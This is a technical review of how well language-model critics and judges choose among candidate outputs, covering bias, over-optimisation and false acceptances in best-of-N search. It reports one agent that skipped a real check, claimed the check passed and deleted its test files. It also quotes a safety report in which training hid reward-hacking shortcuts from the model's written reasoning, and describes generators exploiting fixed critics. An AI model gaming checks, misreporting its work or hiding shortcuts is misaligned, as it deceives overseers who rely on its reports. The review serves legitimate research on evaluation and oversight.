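Bai and colleagues had a separate model rewrite each proposal as a neutral summary to remove persuasive claims. Critics that could reason freely still found shortcuts. Reinforcement learning lowered their accuracy from 54.6% to 40.3% as their analyses became shorter and more superficial. When critics first had to compare the two solutions on a fixed list of criteria, the same training raised accuracy from 55.6% to 60.7%.

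Some metadata describes where a candidate came from. The selector in *Decided or Open?* (2026) ranks patches without reading them, using 46 features such as how many configurations of a repair system produced a patch, which ones they were and how high each ranked it. Such features can help because a patch that many configurations find independently is more likely to be right. But a selector that has learned to favor certain configurations may choose badly when the configurations change.

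Cues such as patch length can work on one model's patches and fail on another's. Always choosing the shortest patch worked better than Sunkaraneni and colleagues' comparator on patches by Gemma-4-31B. On patches by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the same rule succeeded only 29.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for random choice.

A critic can also have the right evidence and fail to use it. In one case from *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026), a small Llama critic guided a search for the best way to predict people's incomes. In every round, it repeated that a method called LightGBM had scored 0.930. Yet all its later proposals scored lower, and the last one, which used a different method, scored 0.651. The search still ended with the 0.930 solution, but only because the system kept the best result instead of following the critic's latest advice.

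## Which errors critics catch and which they miss

A critic improves the choice among candidates only if it detects a difference that bears on which one is correct and gives that difference enough weight. A flaw that all the candidates share can't change the choice, and neither can one that the critic identifies but leaves out of its score. A critic can therefore find many real flaws and still choose little better than chance.

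### Contradictions, edge cases and skipped checks

Critics do well when candidates contradict each other. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, a selector built around such contradictions. It divides each solution into steps, merges the steps that several solutions share, and finds where the solutions diverge. The judge then reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch. In a word problem about pizza, the judge rejected one branch for mixing up quantities from different pizza sizes and another for counting a person called Kate, whom the problem gave no reason to count. Both mistakes are easy to overlook in a fluent solution unless the judge can compare it with one that doesn't make them.

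Comparing outputs exposes failures on edge cases in the same way. For example, it exposed a program in Singh and colleagues' tests that was too slow for large inputs.

An agent's trajectory shows when it skipped a check. A skipped check separated the failed attempt from the successful one in the slow-query case from Kwok and colleagues, in which an ordinary judge usually gave both attempts the same score. Claude Opus 4.5 made both attempts at the task, query-optimize, which was to speed up a query on a dictionary database without changing its output. To confirm that the output hadn't changed, the agent needed the result of the original query. In the successful attempt, the agent waited 5 minutes and 3 seconds for that result and found that the two outputs matched.

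In the other attempt, the agent stopped the original query twice, the second time after 5 minutes and 2 seconds. It then copied the database, added indexes to the copy to speed it up, and compared the original query's results on the copy with the new query's results on the real database. That comparison isn't reliable because the query returns 500 sorted rows, and if several rows tie for the last places, the two databases may return different ones. The agent reported that its check had passed and deleted the test files, but its query failed the hidden test.

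The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reliably noted in its written analyses that this agent had never tested the two queries against each other on the real database. But it described this decisive error as a minor difference, calling one attempt "slightly cleaner", which helps to explain the ties.

The 2026 study *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* examined wrong verdicts by leading models on agents' work. It found that judges often accept partial evidence as proof that an agent has met a requirement, but also invent requirements that nobody set. In coding tasks, GPT-5.4 frequently treated optional conditions as mandatory.

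### Mistakes that every candidate shares

Comparing candidates doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) measured how often the right answer is missing from every sample. Three open reasoning models answered 150 competition problems 16 times each, and the majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect selector would have failed in the other 57%.

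A second critic helps only if its mistakes differ from the first critic's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to share errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialized judging model. Checking for contradictions doesn't solve this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models that share an internally consistent mistake don't contradict one another.

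The study of agentic tasks is more encouraging. It found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. Judges could differ on many borderline cases and still make the same confident mistakes, which are the ones where a second opinion would be most valuable.

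### When the right answer is in the minority

Critics are often at their worst where they should be most useful, on questions where a right answer exists but a vote would reject it. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a generator correctly answered each of 15,336 questions, then had a judge rank the reasoning behind different attempts without seeing the final answers. On questions that the generator rarely got right, the judge ranked a right candidate above a wrong one less than half the time. The judge's accuracy rose with the share of right attempts, reaching half of its total gain over chance when about 15% of the attempts were right.

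One possible explanation was that the judge saw more wrong candidates on these questions. To test this, Ji and colleagues gave it exactly two right and six wrong candidates each time, and the pattern remained. They conclude that questions with few right answers also tend to produce wrong reasoning that is hard to tell from right reasoning. The pattern also appeared when the judge was a different model from the one that generated the candidates.

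A judge may also defer to the majority. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues found that an ordinary language-model judge chose correctly on 89.60% of problems where the majority was right, but on only 6.70% of those where a minority was right. AgentAuditor scored 97.28% and 65.35%, respectively. Part of its advantage may come from training on examples in which the number of supporters did not reveal the right answer. Deference to the majority isn't universal, since the ordinary judge scored 72.73% on a set of competition problems when a minority was right. These tests used small, older models.

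A critic that overrules majority answers will sometimes overrule a correct one. Ma and Zhang call a change from wrong to right a rescue, and a change from right to wrong a regression. Accuracy rises only if rescues outnumber regressions, and there are usually many more opportunities for regressions. Suppose the majority is right on 800 out of 1,000 questions, and a minority is right on another 100. A critic that rescues half of those 100 makes the results worse if it also overturns more than 50 (6.25%) of the 800.

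*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) reports such a loss in a test on planning workflows. A verifier corrected 90 wrong majority choices but overturned 175 right ones. It did better than random choice, which would have corrected only about 66 of the same errors, but it overrode the majority too often.

Using the critic more cautiously gives better results. When Ji and colleagues combined the judge's rankings with the vote counts, accuracy rose from 63.82% for the vote alone to about 70.9%. Ma and Zhang had a model write eight programs for each problem, and replaced the vote's answer only if at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.59 wrong answers per 100 cases and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Eight more rounds of written reasoning by the same model, under the same rule, changed hardly any answers.

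### Position, length, style and family

Researchers test for position bias by swapping the order of two candidates and asking the judge again. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did this with four judges and 1,200 pairs each. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. A judge choosing at random would reverse its verdict in 50% of pairs. Some of the summaries may have been about equally good, in which case a reversal matters little.

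*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options and found that they favored early ones more strongly as the list got longer. Numbering the options in reverse didn't remove this preference, so the models were responding to the order and not to the numbers. Scoring candidates separately doesn't avoid position bias entirely, because a scoring guide is itself a list of options. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), some judges favor the score listed first and others the score listed last. Averaging over a few random orderings of the scores reduces the error for most models.

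In the workflow test, the verifier chose a plan with more steps than the majority's in 52.6% of its wrong interventions, compared with 27.8% of its corrections. Always choosing the shorter candidate would not reliably prevent these errors. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' tests, that rule worked on one model's patches but failed badly on another's.

Critics can reject a correct answer because its style is unfamiliar. For the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models, about 60–65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as right. Many of the right answers they rejected were competition mathematics solutions, some of which used uncommon notation or an unusual derivation. A selector that makes such rejections could discard the one candidate that solved a problem by a different route.

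The evidence that judges favor their own model family is mixed. A judge may prefer its family's outputs because they are better, which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tries to correct for. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma judge favored its own family 3.80 percentage points more than other judges did, and the Llama judge 2.63 points more, while the Qwen judge favored its own family 2.78 points less. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every model it tested on images and text. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which used human scores to control for differences in difficulty and quality, found no family effect distinguishable from chance.

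Style and labels may explain part of this conflict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints, which reveal nothing about the writing style of the model that chose them. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. Judges scored a set higher when it was labelled as their own work and lower when it was labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. It therefore makes sense to hide where candidates came from when a critic chooses among them. Family preference matters mainly when several models supply the candidates, because it can't favor one candidate over another if they all come from the same model.

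### How a high correlation can hide bad choices

People often test a judge by measuring the correlation between its scores and true quality across many tasks. As with AUC, a judge can do better on this measure by giving lower scores to outputs on harder tasks. The following example is invented.

| Task | True quality of A, B and C | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90, 80, 70 | 80, 80, 80 |
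| Medium | 60, 50, 40 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Hard | 30, 20, 10 | 20, 20, 20 |

The correlation over all nine candidates is 0.95, but the judge's choices are no better than random. If the judge gave A one point less and C one point more on every task, the correlation would only fall to 0.94, but the judge would choose the worst candidate every time. The average quality of its choices would be 40, compared with 50 for random choice and 60 for a perfect selector, so its recovery would be −100%.

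Subtracting each task's average from the scores before calculating the correlation measures the skill that selection needs. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) did this for 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, each with a stored quality score that served as the truth. GPT-5 scored every response separately from 0 to 100, and the system kept the highest-scoring one for each prompt, breaking ties at random.

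The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with true quality across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in true quality, so most of the agreement was about which prompts had better responses. The judge picked the best of four responses to a prompt 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and recovered 21.0% of the possible gain over random choice. It also used only about 20 different scores, which left 67% of pairs tied.

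Landesberg found a gap between the two correlations for all five judges in a smaller test on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The strongest judge did well on both measures, so low recovery isn't inevitable. But the choice of candidates can make a weak judge look strong. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt in the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, although it was no better at telling the original four apart. Rescaling the scores without changing their order also made the five judges look better, raising their overall correlations by about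 23% on average while leaving recovery practically unchanged.

### Planted failures in research agents' work

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested which errors judges overlook, which correlations don't show. Their benchmark, REFLECT, covers agents that search for information and write long reports. They started with real trajectories and reports, chose a place in each, and checked that it was free of a particular failure. A language model then rewrote that place to introduce the failure and left everything else unchanged. Two human annotators confirmed that the failure was present in the new version and absent from the original.

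Some of the edits are very small. One swaps two citation numbers, so each claim points to the wrong source. Another changes "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound, in a statement about fertilizer. A third reverses a recommendation about which traffic model to use in which conditions.

REFLECT contains 472 such pairs. A judge scores the two versions separately and succeeds only if it gives the original the higher score. The table gives the success rates of three judges that read the whole trajectory or report.

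| Planted failure | Pairs | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: repetitive searches | 29 | 41.4% | 20.7% | 37.9% |
| Reasoning: shallow reflection on results | 40 | 40.0% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Reasoning: invented or omitted evidence | 71 | 33.8% | 21.1% | 19.7% |
| Tools: wrong tool | 11 | 90.9% | 81.8% | 63.6% |
| Tools: wrong search terms or irrelevant results | 67 | 55.2% | 49.3% | 59.7% |
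| Tools: claims that the sources don't support | 54 | 37.0% | 51.9% | 46.3% |
| Report: gaps or digressions | 58 | 39.7% | 29.3% | 39.7% |
| Report: false or poorly supported claims | 83 | 33.7% | 37.3% | 51.8% |
| Report: contradictions or poor structure | 29 | 48.3% | 48.3% | 55.2% |
| Report: poor language | 30 | 36.7% | 26.7% | 43.3% |

The judges usually noticed when an agent had used the wrong tool, though only 11 pairs tested this. They were much worse at noticing invented or missing evidence, which requires checking one part of a long trajectory against another. When judges read each trajectory or report as a whole and scored it on its own, none exceeded 45.7% on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use or 47.5% on reports.

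These rates understate what the judges can detect, because a tie counts as a failure. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on the 140 reasoning pairs. Choosing at random would succeed half the time, so the model must have given most pairs equal scores. Equal scores may be reasonable when two long reports differ by one grammatical error, but they are harder to defend when one report names the wrong chemical.

Judges did better when they read only the altered step or passage (plus, for trajectories, what came before it). GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning failures rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. But nobody knows in advance which step is wrong, so a critic would have to examine every step. It would also need to read the whole output, because problems such as shallow reflection and drifting off topic were easier to spot in context.

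### Why a larger set is harder even if comparison helps

Wang, He and colleagues also put each original in a set with four to seven flawed versions. Judges picked out the original less often than they had preferred it in single pairs, and the drop was largest for trajectories. The judges scored each version separately, so this result doesn't contradict the evidence that reading candidates together helps. The original was less likely to win because it had to outscore every flawed version, not just one. If it had an independent 50% chance of outscoring each, it would outscore all of four only about 6% of the time. The real comparisons aren't independent, since the original's score is the same in each, but adding flawed versions can only make success less likely.

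A judge reads candidates differently when it compares them. In REFLECT, the most accurate judges read two versions together and reasoned before choosing. Landesberg found that direct comparison raised GPT-5's recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% in choices between two responses, mostly by eliminating ties.

That advantage may not hold in larger sets. When GPT-4.1-mini compared all six pairs among four responses, it recovered 12.3% of the possible gain, against 26.2% with separate scores. GPT-5 recovered 68.6% with comparison and 79.8% with separate scores, in a pilot with only 40 prompts. A less complete test with four responses had favored comparison, 51.3% to 20.7%, so the question remains open. The composition of the set matters too. Each REFLECT set has one unaltered original, while the mathematics problems on which GenSelect did well often had several correct solutions.

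### Testing whether a critic is fit for selection

A useful test uses candidates from the generator that the critic will work with, and measures the within-task correlation, the share of ties and the share of the possible gain that the critic recovers. Landesberg estimates that a critic needs a within-task correlation of about 0.42 to recover half of the possible gain among four candidates, although that figure may not hold for other kinds of task.

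The test should also report results separately for tasks with both right and wrong candidates, since the choice matters only there. In *GRACE* (2026), a system that answers questions about tables of data, the selector chose a correct candidate in 86.3% of the cases that had one. But a random pick would have succeeded in about 81% of those cases, because many contained mostly correct candidates. The selector's recovery, the share of the gap between random and perfect selection that it closed, was only 27%. OpenHands avoided this problem by testing selection only on tasks with both right and wrong candidates. GRACE's selector was also worse at recognizing that no candidate was acceptable than at ranking candidates.

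Within the mixed tasks, counting rescues and regressions separately shows whether a critic can find the right answer when it is outnumbered or merely follows the majority. Breaking the results down by type of error shows which errors it misses. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tests for blind spots that a critic shares with the generator by having six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers, without being told which model wrote each one. A model that accepts wrong answers from every model is lenient, but one that accepts its own more readily probably makes the same mistake when judging as when answering.

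A breakdown of which errors critics catch and miss needs to cover many tasks. Ma and Zhang let a stronger model overrule a weaker one's vote when enough of the stronger model's eight answers agreed. When seven had to agree, 84% of the changes corrected a wrong answer, compared with 54% when all eight had to. The unanimous cases came from only five different questions, so they are weak evidence that requiring more agreement makes the changes less reliable.

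## What happens when many samples are searched for a high score

A larger pool of samples contains more correct candidates, but also more wrong ones that look correct. Suppose one wrong program in 500 has features that a critic scores too highly, such as thorough comments and a confident account of its testing. Eight wrong programs will rarely include one, but 2,000 will include about four, and the critic may score them above every correct program in the pool. Sceptics therefore see best-of-N as optimisation against the critic, because the search returns whatever the critic scores highest, whether or not it is correct.

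Over-optimisation means searching so hard for a high score that the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. This eventually happened with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier.

### The ceiling set by false acceptances

The problem is easiest to calculate for a critic that only accepts or rejects. Suppose a share p of the generator's outputs is correct, and the critic accepts all of these and also a share f of the wrong ones. Then a random accepted output is correct with probability

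p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. Drawing more samples raises the chance that the critic accepts at least one, but not the chance that an accepted output is right. The table shows the results for f = 0.05, assuming the system returns one accepted output at random, or nothing if the critic rejects them all.

| Correct share of samples | Chance that an accepted output is correct | 8 samples: right / wrong answer returned | 64 samples: right / wrong answer returned |
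|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% / 5% | 95% / 5% |
| 10% | 69% | 49% / 22% | 69% / 31% |
| 1% | 17% | 7% / 32% | 16% / 82% |

On the hardest task, increasing the number of samples from 8 to 64 raises the share of right answers by 9 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 50. For the ceiling to reach 90% on this task, the critic could accept only about one in every 900 wrong outputs. The ceiling would be lower if the critic also rejected some correct outputs.

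*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect using unit tests as the critic. Models wrote at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The original tests decided which programs to accept, and a much larger set of hidden tests then checked whether the accepted programs were correct. Weaker models had more incorrect programs accepted. For many of them, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling could make these models match GPT-4o.

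Stroebl and colleagues also penalized mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost between 0 and 8, and returning nothing scored 0. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below 10. With a penalty of c for a wrong program, returning an accepted program raises the expected score only if its chance of being correct is above c/(1 + c), or 80% for a penalty of 4.

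A mix of easy and hard tasks produces such a low optimum. Suppose f = 0.05, the penalty is 4, and the generator is right 50% of the time on half of the tasks and 1% of the time on the rest. The average reward is then highest with two attempts per task and negative with five or more. The first attempts mostly produce right answers on easy tasks, while later ones mostly produce false acceptances on hard tasks.

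An answer that the critic accepts only after a long search deserves less trust. *Mining or Synthesis* (2026) gives the chance that an accepted answer is wrong as (1 − p)f divided by the share of attempts that pass, where p is the chance that an attempt is correct and f is the chance that the critic passes a wrong one. If f is 1% and one attempt in 50 passes, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. When human experts re-marked accepted answers to mathematics problems, the share of false ones rose with the number of attempts needed, and language-model judges underestimated that share. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that measured accuracy was higher with automatic marking than with marking by hand, and that sampling more answers did not close the gap.

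### When wrong answers get the highest scores

Picking a random accepted output never gets less reliable on a given task as N grows. Picking the highest score can, because it depends on the extremes. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of n scores is roughly

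mean + standard deviation × √(2 ln n)

Suppose a reward model gives correct answers an average score of 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and wrong answers an average score of 55 with a standard deviation of 7.

| Samples | Highest score of a correct answer | Highest score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| 64 | 74.4 | 75.2 |
| 1,000 | 78.6 | 81.0 |

Correct answers have the advantage at first because their average is higher. Wrong answers overtake them because their scores vary more. Yano and colleagues estimate the crossover at

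n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

which is about 23 here. This is a rough guide, since it leaves out how many of the samples are correct. It is also very sensitive to the spread of the scores. If the standard deviation for wrong answers were 6 instead of 7, the crossover would move from 23 samples to about 270,000.

A test on pairs can't reveal this danger. In the example, the reward model scores the correct answer higher in 72% of pairs, well above chance. That guarantees that two samples are better than one, but the result with thousands of samples depends on rare, very high scores that seldom appear in a test on ordinary pairs. Conversely, a scorer that does worse than chance on pairs may eventually improve with more samples if its very highest scores go to correct answers.

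Yano and colleagues applied six recent reward models to answers that Brown and colleagues had collected, 10,000 for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a generator. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which can put wrong answers at the top when N is large. As N grew, coverage rose quickly, while the accuracy of the selected answers often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell. The generators were older models, including Pythia-12B and Llama-3-8B, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

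### How far best-of-N moves from the generator

Researchers measure the amount of optimisation by how far the selected outputs differ from what the generator would normally produce. Imagine ranking all possible outputs by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-n makes an output at rank u more or less likely by a factor of n·u^(n−1). With n = 8, the very best output becomes eight times as likely, while one in the middle becomes one-sixteenth as likely. The average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

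log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula uses the natural logarithm, which gives the divergence in nats, and assumes no tied scores. The divergence is 1.20 nats for n = 8 and 3.17 for n = 64. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) explains such numbers by considering a system that samples until an output falls in some chosen set. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the chance that one sample falls in the set. By this measure, best-of-8 is about as selective as accepting only the top 30% of outputs, and best-of-64 the top 4%.

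The formula does not depend on which critic is used. Selecting with a perfect critic moves the distribution of outputs as far from the generator as selecting with one that scores at random, so the divergence measures how much the system searched but not whether the search helped.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. A small model then picked the best of n responses, and the gold model scored that response.

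The gold score first rose and then fell, following the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence. The constant α describes the early gain and β how quickly over-optimisation eats it up, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted those for up to 60,000. Bigger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. A larger generator gained less from selection but reached its peak at about the same divergence.

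These experiments used GPT-3 models and treated a larger model's preferences as the truth. They show how a smaller model's preferences diverge from the larger one's under optimization pressure, which may not match how either model's preferences diverge from what people want. Because d is a square root, best-of-8 already covers about a third of the distance that best-of-60,000 covers, which suggests why harm can appear early.

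### A weak judge under pressure

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested over-optimisation with much newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and was told to argue in each critique that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged whether the solution was correct, and the score was the probability it gave to "yes".

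The researchers could use these pools to calculate the effect of any amount of selection without generating more solutions. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest score) to 50 (highest), best-of-n picks the one at rank k with probability (k/50)^n − ((k − 1)/50)^n. The top solution has a 2% chance of being picked at n = 1 and a 33% chance at n = 20.

On ten programming questions from LiveCodeBench, raising the number of samples n from 1 to 20 made the judge more confident in the selected solutions, but fewer of them were correct. When the judge also read a critique of each solution, its approval was lower and accuracy no longer fell as n rose. Adding a rebuttal, in which Sonnet defended the solution, raised accuracy further. Letting Sonnet think longer before it answered, without critiques, also raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell as n rose.

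The other two sets of tasks gave different results. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, choosing answers with the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, so even a weak judge doesn't always lead to over-optimisation. On proofs in the formal language Lean, critiques helped, but rebuttals lowered accuracy and extra thinking worked better than debate.

Arcadia Alignment also optimised the critic, by using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one. This made no clear difference to accuracy, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit or a small harm. A follow-up suggests that extra critiques help mainly by letting the judge's score be averaged over them. Averaging over several ordinary critiques improved results a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little in most settings.

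The harshest critiques did help on five of the ten programming questions, typically by giving a numerical counterexample. One question asks how long a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. Sonnet had guessed a formula from the one example in the question. A weak critique checked several small cases, concluded that the formula matched them, and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. A stronger one pointed out that the formula gives 6 for N = 2 and M = 1, claimed that the correct answer was 4, and reduced the judge's confidence to 0. The correct answer is 5, so the judge was right to reject the formula, but the critique that persuaded it also gave a wrong value.

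The study is small, with 28 questions in the main experiments, because producing the full set of solutions, critiques and rebuttals cost about $500 per question. The questions were chosen because Sonnet solved them in between 5% and 60% of its attempts, although 30 randomly selected questions showed similar trends. Sonnet worked with its reasoning mode turned off, and the judge answered in one word. Letting the judge reason on the programming questions mainly raised its accuracy without critiques. Every question had a checkable answer, so the study doesn't show what happens on tasks without one.

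### A critic that can rank plans but not survive a search

A critic's accuracy depends on where the candidates come from. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simulated robot in a maze. The critic was a model that judges plans by predicting where their actions will take the robot. From each of 300 starting states, it ranked eight plans from each of three sources. The researchers then ran every plan in the simulator to see where the robot ended up.

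| Source of the plans | Rank correlation with real results | Best of eight picked | Real error of the picked plan | Average over-optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Plans from a generator trained to reach goals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |
| Plans found by searching for a good prediction | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |

Random choice would pick the best of eight 12.5% of the time. The same critic was therefore useful on recorded actions but useless on plans that a search had already optimised to score highly with it. The search adjusted a plan up to 90 times, each time in the direction that improved the predicted result. In a related test, the real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 adjustments and was 23.4 after 90, while the gap between the predicted and real results nearly doubled.

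The critic ranked the recorded actions most accurately but made its worst final choices from them, because nobody had chosen those actions with the current goal in mind, and even a good critic needs good candidates. Choosing among 100 unadjusted plans from the trained generator gave a real error of 20.2, lower than the search achieved after any number of steps that Liu and colleagues tested.

The collapse to −0.03 may overstate the damage. Plans that come from the same search may be closer in quality, which makes them harder to rank. Mazes are also very different from language. Adjusting a plan step by step is a more aggressive search than drawing samples, since it can reach plans that the generator would almost never produce. Best-of-N resembles the second row of the table more than the third, at least when N is small.

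### Selecting with a critic and training against it

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely. If the generator produces a certain misleading program once in a million attempts, best-of-64 will return it at most 64 times in a million, however highly the critic scores it. Best-of-n also leaves the generator unchanged, so an output that fools the critic on one task doesn't make similar outputs more likely on the next.

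Reinforcement learning has neither limit, because it changes the generator a little after every batch, so a trick that earned a high score once becomes more common and can spread to other tasks. In OpenAI's summarization work, training could typically reach a divergence of about 10 nats from the original model before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples per question to diverge that far.

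Gao and colleagues found that training needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. At the same reward-model score, however, the two performed similarly, and training reached a slightly higher peak in true quality. Unlike best-of-n, training can easily continue past that peak. A common precaution is to penalize divergence from the original generator, but in Gao and colleagues' tests this worked like stopping early and gave no better true score at the same divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that such a penalty can fail entirely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, because some generators can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original.

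Training can also spoil the evidence that a critic relies on. In a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of training on a model's written reasoning. The estimate comes from an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of that run, reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to a high score, became harder to see:

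- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions elsewhere. If the last two figures in the list measure the same behavior, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

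A selector that reads trajectories could also favor undisclosed shortcuts. If two programs take the same shortcut, it may reject the one where the model disclosed it and keep the other. But selection can only choose among the undisclosed shortcuts that the generator already produces, while training made the generator produce more of them.

The two methods overlap when developers train the next generator on outputs that a critic selected, a common way to produce data for reasoning models. Stroebl and colleagues warn that wrong outputs the critic accepted then become training examples, and that models may learn to exploit the critic's weaknesses instead of solving the task.

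### Critics that keep learning

One reply to the objection is to keep training the critic as the generator changes. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator and a critic against each other, with an outside validator to settle disputes. The critic reads an output and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false date in a biography or an input on which a program fails. The validator then has to check only that point. The critic earns the reward if it is right and the generator earns it otherwise, so the critic can't win by making up errors.

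For biographies, the validator compared the disputed fact with Wikipedia. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, and training raised the share of correct facts in them from 65.3% to 88.9% with about 77,000 checks. Checking every fact gave 86.7% and took about 439,000 checks, while training against an ordinary reward model gave 72.3%.

Wu and colleagues also tried the method with a fixed critic that didn't learn. On programming tasks, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the generator learned to avoid the errors the critic looked for. With a critic that learned, the share stayed above 39%. On HumanEval, the generator's success rate rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the fixed critic and to 93.3% with the learning one.

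A generator can also exploit a fixed critic in a less obvious way, by saying less. In a biography-writing test with a smaller model, training against the fixed critic led to slightly higher factual precision than training against the learning one (82.5% against 81.7%), partly because the generator included less information. Its biographies contained an average of 17.8 correct facts, compared with 21.6 for the generator trained against the learning critic and 19.6 before any training.

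RLAC depends on its validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, precision ended at 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. RLAC therefore needs fewer outside checks but still needs some, and it works only if someone can settle a specific dispute even when judging the whole output is too hard.

### Fresh checks and smaller searches

A system can also keep one check out of the search and use it only on the winner. The score used to select the winner is a poor estimate of its quality, because the search favors candidates whose scores are too high. Stroebl and colleagues could see the false acceptances only because they had a second, longer set of tests. If they had used the original tests both to select programs and to grade them, every accepted program would have counted as correct.

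A second check helps more when it shares fewer mistakes with the first. On the hardest task in the first table, 1% of samples are correct and the critic accepts 5% of wrong ones, so an accepted output has a 17% chance of being correct. If a second check also accepts 5% of wrong outputs, but independently of the first, only 0.25% of wrong outputs pass both, and the chance rises to 80%. If it accepts exactly the same wrong outputs as the first, the chance stays at 17%.

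The simplest remedy is to search fewer samples, though no single number is safe everywhere. Accuracy fell within 20 samples for Arcadia Alignment's judge on programming questions, but only after 400 for Cobbe and colleagues' verifier. A developer who has tasks with known answers can plot accuracy against the number of samples and stop where the curve flattens.

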